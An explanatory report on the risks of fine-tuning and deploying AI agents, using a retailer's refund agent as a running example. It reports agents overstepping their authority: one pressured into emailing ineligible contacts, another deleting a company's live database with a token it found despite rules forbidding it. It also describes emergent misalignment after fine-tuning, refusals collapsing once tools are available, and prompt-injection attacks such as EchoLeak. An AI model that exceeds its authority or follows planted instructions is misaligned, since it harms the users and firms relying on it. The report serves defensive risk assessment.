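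These figures come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which repeated the experiment on a larger scale. To isolate the effect of the flaws, Schreiber and Goldstein trained one version of each model on flawed code and another on sound code. They gave each version 240 neutral sentences to complete, including one about how the speaker would respond to betrayal by a trusted person. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on sound code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on flawed code described threatening the person with a gun.

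GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one run. The two models affected in both runs each have more than 200 billion parameters. The misbehaviour tended to appear late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the improvement on the task.

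Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long, but someone has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop. Stopping at a safe point may also be impossible on a commercial service. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, customers can use saved versions of a model only from the end of each full pass through the data, whereas the safe stopping points in the experiment all came within a single pass. With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a partial substitute for stopping early. Training with a much lower learning rate, which makes smaller changes at each step, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

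The broadest measurements on recent models come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice will obviously give more of it. For each behaviour they calculated:

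Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the share afterwards. Δ is 0 if the share hasn't changed and 1 if every answer is now bad. If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, Δ is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4.

The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The tuning method applied to only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, which may be why so little changed. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect damage rather than a change in its aims. Gemma-4-31B, one of the two newest models, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception.

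Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, and several of their affected models have far fewer than 200 billion parameters. The results don't strictly conflict, since Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used flawed code while Domingues and colleagues averaged over many kinds of bad data. But a deployer should not assume that a small model is safe to tune.

A short test can also miss the problem. After training on flawed code, the models in this experiment averaged no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of tuned models with identical results on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

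For twelve of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and misbehaviour barely increased. This suggests that careful fine-tuning is less risky than the 2023 results imply, at least under the fairly gentle settings they used. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds a reason not to rely on any single result. Training misaligned models on a few good examples at first seemed to realign them almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths matched, further training could make the models misaligned again.

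Emergent misalignment is therefore real but hard to predict from a model's name, its size or a quick look at the data. Most businesses won't train on thousands of deliberately bad answers, but the retailer's old conversations might contain many bad ones, such as excuses that staff invented to avoid paying refunds.

### What fine-tuning services check

Companies that sell fine-tuning do some of this testing. Microsoft screens a customer's training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* page states that the company checks its own models, including all fine-tuned ones. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide tells customers to compare the tuned model with the original on examples held back from training, but those examples measure how well the model does the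 customer's task.

Passing the service's safety checks is useful evidence about the harms they look for, but it can't rule out all harmful behavior. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) notes that a tuned model may appear harmless in evaluation and misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The checks can also give inconsistent results. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed with the same data and settings that had passed earlier. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. This is only one customer's account, but it is a reason for customers to keep records of their own tests.

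Fewer businesses will be able to rely on OpenAI's checks because the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, the model used in Betley's experiment, on 14 January 2027. Businesses can still fine-tune open models, but one that does so on its own computers has no outside check unless it arranges one.

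### Harms that a general list leaves out

An example of a failed data check in Microsoft's documentation lists three types of harm: hate and unfairness, self-harm, and violence. Almost any business would want to avoid these, but a bank or a shop can break the law in ways that involve none of them.

Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, drew up a list for one sector. Most of them work at Bloomberg, which supplies data and software to financial firms. Their taxonomy has twelve named categories and two open ones, for risks that depend on the country or the product. Some are familiar from general lists, such as discrimination and offensive language. Others belong to finance:

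- "Financial services impartiality" covers advice on whether to buy or sell an investment, and help with finding a broker or a trading strategy.
- "Financial services misconduct" covers non-public information, market manipulation, improper coordination between traders, and bribery.
- "Confidential disclosure" covers sensitive business or personal information that a firm holds about its clients and deals.

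A general taxonomy can include a heading such as "financial advice", but it can't list the specific breaches, because they often depend on facts that are not in the text. A statement that one company plans to buy another may be inside information the day before the announcement and is ordinary news afterwards. Whether a statement is a breach also depends on who makes it. US investment advisers must put their clients' interests first, while brokers who deal with large institutions have a looser duty, so the same recommendation may be acceptable from one firm and not from another. Under the general taxonomy of the industry group MLCommons, financial advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, but that may not satisfy the rules for a regulated firm. A general filter can also block questions that people need to ask for their work, such as when an analyst researching a company may need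 to ask whether it has used child labour.

Gehrmann and colleagues then tested whether existing guardrails could detect the harms on their list. They used data from four exercises in which people with backgrounds in security, engineering and finance tried to make financial question-answering systems fail. For most of the data, at least three trained annotators labelled each item, and the majority label was used. The dataset had 10,400 queries, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 answers, 772 of them unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should block.

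The main measure was F1, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall (R), the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so a guardrail needs both high precision and high recall to score well. The original Llama Guard had a precision of 0.95 on the queries but missed 93% of the unsafe ones, a recall of only 0.07, which gives an F1 of 0.13.

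| Guardrail | F1 on its own test set | F1 on "social media headline risk" | Share of all unsafe queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.83 | 0.55 | 10% |
| AEGIS | 0.76 | 0.58 | 17% |

The middle column covers only "social media headline risk", not financial queries as a whole. This category means content about weapons, drugs, violence or self-harm that would embarrass a firm, so it is close to what these guardrails' makers designed them to catch. The fall in F1 shows that a guardrail can do badly in a new setting even on familiar harms. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that definitions of the category vary, but they don't think this explains most of the difference.

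The last column shows the larger problem of missing categories. In their standard form, ShieldGemma caught almost none of the queries about investment advice and transactions, and AEGIS caught 5% of them. No guardrail flagged a question about how to keep a failure to meet environmental and social standards out of a quarterly disclosure.

Adding the missing categories to the guardrails' instructions raised ShieldGemma's recall on advice and transactions to 73%, but it then flagged 32.8% of the ordinary business questions. Llama Guard 3 caught hardly any more unsafe queries after the change, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. Even a low false alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one query in 10,000 is malicious, a guardrail with a 1% false alarm rate blocks about 100 legitimate queries for each malicious one, even if it catches every attack.

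These guardrails date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow added instructions much better. The test was also hard, because many of the queries were deliberate attacks and the guardrails had not been trained on Bloomberg's definitions. But even a better guardrail would need a list to follow, written by someone who knows the firm's legal duties.

The retailer's list would be shorter than a bank's. It might include telling a customer that a faulty item can't be returned when consumer law allows it, or revealing another customer's address. If staff often made the first mistake in the old conversations, screening the training data for hate, self-harm and violence would not catch it, and the tuned agent could learn to repeat it.

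## What changes when a model gets tools and permissions?

If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the shop owes her a refund, an employee still has to send the money and may notice the mistake. If the model can call a refund tool, it can send the money without anyone checking. Tools can also make a model more capable than it was when the developer tested it. A shop using a refund agent mostly faces the first problem, while a company building a tool to find security flaws may face both. An agent can make a harmful mistake on its own, but access to money or private records also gives outsiders a reason to cause one.

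### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. When the refund agent reads an email, the model has to distinguish the shop's instructions from what a customer wrote. Prompt injection exploits errors in that judgement. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. Anthropic notes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that one instruction planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page.

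How text reaches a model affects how well the model resists malicious instructions in it. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that when an agent fetches an email with a tool, the API marks the email as a tool result, which signals to the model that the text came from elsewhere. When a person pastes the email into their own message, the model can judge its origin only from the wording. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test with reported results, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in pasted text. A retailer that upgraded from Opus 5 could therefore make its agent safer or less safe, depending on whether its software passes emails to the model as tool results or as pasted text. Digital Matters found no figure for the size of the change,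 so the retailer would have to measure it.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. In a system with all three, planted text can make the model look something up and send it to the attacker. The refund agent has all three even before the refund tool is connected, because it reads order records, receives emails from strangers and writes replies. An attacker might email it an instruction to reply with another customer's address. The retailer could prevent this theft without improving the model, by making the order tool return only the sender's own orders. The refund tool would still need its own limits, since a thief can take money without seeing any private data.

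A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold workplace assistant, showed that this danger was real. Copilot is designed to access a company's emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. In January 2025, the security group Aim Labs told Microsoft about an attack it named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an attacker with no login could extract data from Copilot by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections.

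The EchoLeak flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported that Microsoft had fixed it by June 2025, that customers did not have to do anything, and that there was no evidence criminals had used it. The case is therefore good evidence that such data theft is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens. Microsoft, as the integrator, could repair the product for everyone at once. But the possible damage at each company depended on the documents Copilot could open there, and the company's own administrators strongly influenced that access.

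### How often do injections succeed?

Current models resist most planted instructions. The AI security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios in which planted text tries to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or an unintended payment, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they tended to work across different models. Anthropic reports these success rates:

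| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have such safeguards, so that difference should not have favoured Anthropic. Opus 5.5 has since tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest rate of any model tested. A buyer can't use OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra, 0.21%, to rank it against Opus 5, because the figure comes from a different set of attacks, even though it is almost the same as the one for Opus 5.

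A shop that answers thousands of simple emails would probably choose a cheaper model, and cheaper models can be much weaker against attacks. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable version of Sol. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. A retailer that buys Haiku needs the attack success rate for Haiku, since the rate for Opus could be misleading.

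The attack success rate also depends on what the agent does. Anthropic tested several models against attackers who refine their methods, in three settings: writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

| Setting | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
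| Coding | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% | 0.25% |
| Browsing | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% | 0% |

No model resists attacks best in every setting. Mythos 5 resists them slightly better than Opus 5 when coding, but in a browser, attacks on Mythos 5 succeed about eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an older model, Opus 4.6, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. None of these settings is a customer-service inbox, so the retailer can use the figures to see how much the success rate varies, but not to determine its own rate. Buyers of other models may have less information, since in June 2026 VentureBeat singled out Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 as the one that separated results by setting.

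The safeguards in the last column are software around the model. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and for browsing a second classifier blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. The Decoder covered the zero for browsing, across 129 scenarios, under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result applies to Anthropic's own products with the strongest safeguards on. A retailer that builds its own agent through the API would have to find out which of those safeguards it gets and build or buy the rest. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

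### What can the retailer calculate?

A success rate per attempt doesn't tell the retailer how likely a successful attack is over a year. For that it also needs the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and there are n attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the retailer receives 60 emails a year with planted instructions, and each succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan benchmark. The chance that all 60 fail is 0.995⁶⁰, or about 74%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. With 600 such emails, it is about 95%.

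| Success rate per attempt | 60 hostile emails | 600 hostile emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (Opus 5) | 11% | 70% |
| 0.5% (Opus 4.8) | 26% | 95% |
| 3.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 85% | almost 100% |

A retailer that uses the best model in the table but attracts 600 attacks is more likely to suffer a successful attack than one that uses Opus 4.8 and attracts 60. The system card reports p, the probability that an attack succeeds, at least for the developer's test, but only the retailer can count the hostile emails it receives.

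The retailer also knows what a success would cost. For 60 emails a year and a 0.5% success rate, the expected number of successes is n × p, or 0.3 a year. If the agent can refund at most $50 at a time, the expected loss is at most $15 a year, which the retailer might reasonably ignore. The loss from leaked customer addresses is harder to put a figure on, and a refund limit doesn't reduce it.

The formula for P assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. Test results don't fit this assumption. In the coding test, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of them succeeded against Opus 5. Under the assumption, attackers would have broken about 27 of the scenarios, but they broke 13. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for an older model. One strong attack succeeded 4.7%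 of the time, which implies a chance of more than 99% within 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%.

These gaps suggest that some deployments are easy to attack and others very hard, and that an average hides the difference. About 1.7% of attempts succeeded in the 13 scenarios that attackers broke, and none succeeded in the other 27. If the refund agent resembled the weaker group, the chance that at least one of 60 hostile emails would succeed would be about 65%, instead of the 29% that the overall average implies. The retailer can't tell from the average which group its agent belongs to, so it has to test attacks on its own system to find out.

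Real attackers violate the assumption in a more dangerous way, because they learn. An attacker whose first email fails can read the agent's reply, reword the email and try again, which makes later attempts more likely to work. An attacker who finds an email that works can also send it again. If the 20th of the 60 emails succeeded and the last 40 were copies that also succeeded, the retailer would lose $2,050 at the $50 limit, compared with an expected loss of $15.

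Anthropic considers its adaptive tests deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the system and risk detection when they try repeatedly. An online shop has less of this protection than most organisations, because anyone can email it from as many addresses as they like and the agent answers. The retailer can limit the damage without a better estimate of p, for example by capping the agent's total daily refunds and alerting staff when several emails share unusual wording.

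### Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse with tools?

Sometimes the person giving the instructions wants to do harm. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and they have often measured refusals in conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes an early warning from Kumar and colleagues in 2024. A browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

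Newer experiments show more clearly what causes the difference. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests under several conditions. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Instructions for an agent, but no tools | Tools available, but told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
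|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Qwen3-32B refused nearly all requests in chat, but less than a third of the same requests when it had tools and was told to act. Agent-style instructions alone made little difference. Refusals fell once the tools were available, even when the instructions were to answer in words, and fell further when the instructions called for action. A separate model judged the chat answers, while the researchers counted harmful tool calls in the other cases. This difference in scoring might account for a few percentage points, but probably not for the full 67-point drop.

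Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, whether or not the model had tools. But when it had tools, the signal of harm had to be much stronger before the model refused. A developer can't fix this just by training the model to recognise more kinds of harm.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models that had refused a harmful request in chat made an unsafe call when given a matching request with tools. Its 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and fixed rules identified 20 forbidden actions, such as placing an order without the required approval. The share was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B and 10% for Command R 7B. Command R's figure was low because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Artificially restoring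 the internal signal associated with refusal prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and less than half in most models. In the cases where it worked, the model usually called no tool at all instead of making a safer call, so this would be a poor fix for an agent that needs tools to do its work.

The deployer's instructions strongly affect whether a model avoids forbidden tool calls. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six commercial and open models, mostly with prompts designed to get past refusals. They varied a few sentences at the end of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes for its agent. GPT-5.2 avoided every forbidden tool call in 31% of runs with neutral instructions, 73% with instructions to check that each action was authorised, and 16% with instructions to call tools proactively. For Claude Sonnet 4.5,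 the figures were 80%, 95% and 74%. A retailer might well add a line encouraging its agent to look things up before answering, and the developer would have no way to include that line in its tests.

A deployer that checks only what its agent writes can miss forbidden actions. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them. In one example, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while it queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings. The retailer should therefore check the log of tool calls for forbidden actions, even when the agent's reply is a refusal.

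These tests were strict, because in most of the six fields they counted any call to a tool that holds sensitive data as forbidden, even if the model was only exploring its tools. Claude's better figures also came largely from using tools less. It made no tool call in 74% of the neutral runs, and in runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Software that blocked forbidden calls did not noticeably reduce how often the models attempted them, but it lowered the share of runs in which a model's answer disclosed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points. The experiment's more than 17,000 runs cost about $120 in API fees, so even a small retailer could afford a version with its own tools and system prompt.

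Developers have since released several generations of models, and some now report refusals by agents separately. Anthropic found that Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 94% of harmful tasks when operating a computer, without the extra safeguards that its products may add. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests but helped with the largest share of legitimate security work. These figures are more useful to someone building an agent than a refusal rate from chat. However, Anthropic measured them with its own tools and prompts, and the requests concern malware and surveillance more than dishonest refunds.

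### Can tools make a model more capable than the developer measured?

A developer that tests for dangerous capabilities has to choose tools, instructions and a computing budget, and someone else may choose better ones. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call improvements that do not come from a better base model "non-model gains". In the formula B = f(M, S, C), the base model M stays the same while capability rises.

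"Inference gain" comes from using more computing power when the model answers. A new technique of this kind helped Qwen3-4B, a small model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which was generally the better model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A safety result therefore holds for a certain computing budget, which a customer or a criminal with more money can exceed.

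"Systems gain" comes from better tools, instructions and arrangements of several agents. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out cyber-espionage. Building a scaffold is cheap compared with training a model, and anyone can copy the design once it is published.

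"Asset gain" comes from combining a model with something the developer and its testers did not have. Goemans and colleagues mention classified weapons research, undisclosed software flaws, unpublished data on pathogens and specialised hardware. They cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. But they accept that the gain from restricted assets is very hard to estimate, since outsiders can't test with them.

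Developers know about this problem and try to test with strong scaffolds. They can also allow for uncertainty, as OpenAI did when it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI attaches the condition "with the right tools and access" to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. A similar condition applies to low ratings, which a deployer should read as applying to the model with the tools that the developer tried.

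One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and no scaffold has turned a weak model into a leading one. If the base model does set the limit, testing it remains the best way to catch dangerous capabilities. Goemans and colleagues accept that such tests are still relevant. They reply that as easily accessible capabilities improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the most dangerous systems still need a frontier model. They want rules for systems, organisations, agents and cloud services to complement those for models.

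The reply is sound about how many people could build a dangerous system, but it doesn't show how often a customer's system exceeds the capabilities the developer measured. Goemans and colleagues give examples of such systems but no estimate of how common they are, and they call for better measurements. They also accept that most products built on frontier models do not significantly extend what AI can do.

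The retailer can still leave tests for weapons and advanced hacking to the developer. A company that sells an agent for finding security flaws can't, because its product is built to outperform the bare model at something dangerous. A laboratory that connects a model to unpublished pathogen data can't either, since no developer has tested that combination. The retailer's order records could also help a model do harm, though on a smaller scale. A model could use them to write a scam message that mentions a customer's real parcel and delivery date, which is one more reason to restrict the records that the agent can open.

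## What changes when a model acts without close supervision?

The retailer can connect a refund tool to its agent and still have an employee approve every payment. As the deployer, it chooses how many steps the agent takes without approval, which actions need approval, and which ones staff can undo.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as separate from what the agent is able to do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised, which makes it highly autonomous but nearly harmless. An agent with many powerful tools may have little autonomy because it asks its user before every step.

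One scheme sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. For the refund agent, the "user" is best understood as the employee in charge of it, not the customer.

| Level | User's role | How the refund agent might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee handles each email and asks the agent to look up an order or draft a sentence |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share the work, and the employee can edit or take over anything the agent is doing |
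| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the case but asks for advice, such as whether a scratch counts as a fault |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for a specified action, such as a refund above $50 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles every case, and the employee can only read the log or switch the agent off |

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to sort their in-house agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But the level alone is a poor measure of danger. A level 5 agent that can issue only $5 vouchers could do less damage than a level 3 agent with access to the shop's bank account. Feng and colleagues also point out that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only one quick approval to reach the same result.

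A deployer can raise the level without meaning to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. On business platforms, an employee typically sets up the agent, but afterwards a new email or a change in a database can start it with no person involved. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without that approval. Four of the 30 products, including HubSpot's, had no documented way to stop an agent. If the retailer set its refund agent to start whenever an email arrived, the agent could move from level 4 to level 5 without anyone deciding that it should.

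Developers deliberately leave some of these choices open. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to follow both the company's policy on when to ask for confirmation and one written by the customer. A good score for asking permission therefore applies to the policy OpenAI used in the test.

Approval also takes time, and people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. If the retailer gets 200 refund requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take almost seven hours. If only 20 exceed $50, checking just those takes 40 minutes, and the employee has a better chance of staying alert. But up to 180 smaller refunds, worth at most $9,000 a day, would then go through unchecked, so the retailer would want a daily cap as well.

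### An agent under pressure from a manager

An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker or prompt injection. For *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, published in September 2026, Ilia Voroshilov simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, a part-time compliance consultant and 415 made-up contacts. An agent had to email quarterly results to clients. It could search the contacts, look up portfolios, read documents and send emails, which went only to a log.

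The firm could lawfully include only current clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to direct marketing. In the main dataset, 14 people met all three conditions. One version of the agent's instructions stated these conditions in a sentence. The other stated only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". Voroshilov argues that small firms often deploy agents in the second way, because a compliance officer knows the rules but nobody writes them down for the agent.

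A simulated manager then complained, up to six times, that the agent had reached too few people. The manager never told the agent to drop a condition. In the most forceful message, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day". If the agent asked whom to include, it received a stock reply that left the decision to the agent.

| Instructions | Complaints | Runs that searched beyond the eligible group | Runs that emailed ineligible people | People emailed per run |
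|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 3 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 14 or 31 |
| Conditions stated | 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 14 or 31 |
| Conditions left out | 6 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 0 to 220 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where the pressure was the same. The paper's abstract compares the 13 runs with the 2 from the milder condition, which exaggerates the effect, but the effect is still large. If the instructions made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 4 and 13 would appear by chance in about one in 400 such experiments.

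The abstract also states that 94% of the recipients in the worst run had given no demonstrable consent. In the detailed results, that group is 131 of 220, or 60%. Another 75 people were ineligible for other reasons, so 94% is the share who should not have received the email. The difference matters legally because marketing to someone without consent carries up to three years in prison in Hong Kong, although 131 such emails would still be serious.

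### What a reviewer of the emails would miss

Stating the conditions did not stop the agent from looking up ineligible people. Every run in the table included at least one overly broad search, and the agent retrieved as many as 213 ineligible contacts even with the conditions stated. The instructions mainly affected whether it then emailed them. A tester who counted only sent emails would have passed 11 of the 15 runs in the second row, although in each of them the agent had looked up people it had no authority to contact.

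A wide search can be innocent if the agent looks through the records and excludes the people who don't belong in the results. A wide search is still a useful warning sign, and Voroshilov leaves open whether fetching personal data for a marketing list is itself a breach. The retailer should therefore log which customer records its agent opens as well as which refunds it sends.

Checking the emails one by one would not have caught the breach either, because each was well written and gave the correct return and benchmark. For high-risk uses, Hong Kong's securities regulator requires a person to review AI output before it reaches anyone, but a reviewer who read all 220 emails might have approved every one. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to compare the list of recipients with the client records. Similarly, an employee could approve thirty plausible refund claims separately and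 never notice that all the money went to one bank card.

The firm's records affected which rule the agent broke. In the main dataset, dropping the investor condition raised the number of candidates from 14 to 94, and the agent generally dropped that condition and kept the consent condition. Voroshilov also built a dataset with 8 eligible people, in which dropping the investor condition gave 19 candidates and dropping the consent condition gave 140. The agent dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs on that dataset.

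He concludes that the agent gave up whichever condition was easiest to drop, regardless of legal weight. His figures don't quite fit this, because dropping consent would have given 140 candidates in the main dataset too. The agent may have protected consent while it had another way to lengthen the list, but only weakly, given the 131 people without consent in the worst run. Either way, two firms with the same model and instructions could break different laws because they keep different records.

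### Four controls

Voroshilov then gave the agent with the vague instructions four controls:

- a statement of the authorised task, repeated at every turn
- a contact search that rejects any query beyond the eligible group
- a log of what the agent was authorised to do and what it did
- a check on the recipients just before each email goes out

With all four controls in place, the agent never searched or wrote beyond the eligible group in 15 runs, and in 13 of them it reached all 14 eligible clients. Without the search restriction, it searched too widely in 11 of 15 runs but never tried to email an ineligible person. With only the log and the final check, it tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt. A last-moment block can prevent harm without ensuring that the agent does its job. The runs with only these two controls took 38 to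 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 with all four, and in two of them the agent reached nobody.

Voroshilov considers each control sufficient by itself, which goes beyond his evidence. He never tested the search restriction alone, and a log cannot block an action. Repeating the task statement works only if the model complies with it, and zero breaches in 15 runs is consistent with a true breach rate as high as 18%. The search restriction and the final check are ordinary software, so they work whatever the model tries to do, provided the firm has written the rule correctly and its records are right.

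The experiment is good evidence that this failure can happen, but it can't show how often it does. It covers one fictional firm and one task, with messages that Voroshilov wrote and breaches that he scored alone. He names the main model only as "deepseek-chat", without a version. The only other model he tested was GPT-4o, by then more than two years old, in two runs that he cut short at 40 steps. It searched far too widely in both runs and emailed at least 28 ineligible people in one. Voroshilov also sells advice on AI governance and designed the controls himself, although he has published the code and logs so that others can check them.

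A company that copies the method should first check its own test system. Voroshilov discarded 51 early runs because his test system had faults. One fault made a wide search return the fifty most compliant contacts first, so the agent had little chance of reaching the wrong people and looked safer than it was.

### Agents that deleted data

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and the hosting company, Railway, required no confirmation.

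Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. The project's written rules prohibited destructive actions, but they did not stop the agent. Afterwards, the agent wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model's explanation of its behaviour need not match the process that caused it.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and agrees with Crane about the token and the missing safeguard. Crane says every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed and that Railway's setup process made the broadest one the easiest to choose. Both attribute the harm to the agent being able to read a token with power over the whole Railway account, and to API deletions taking effect immediately. People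 who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data and now gives API users the same 48 hours, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

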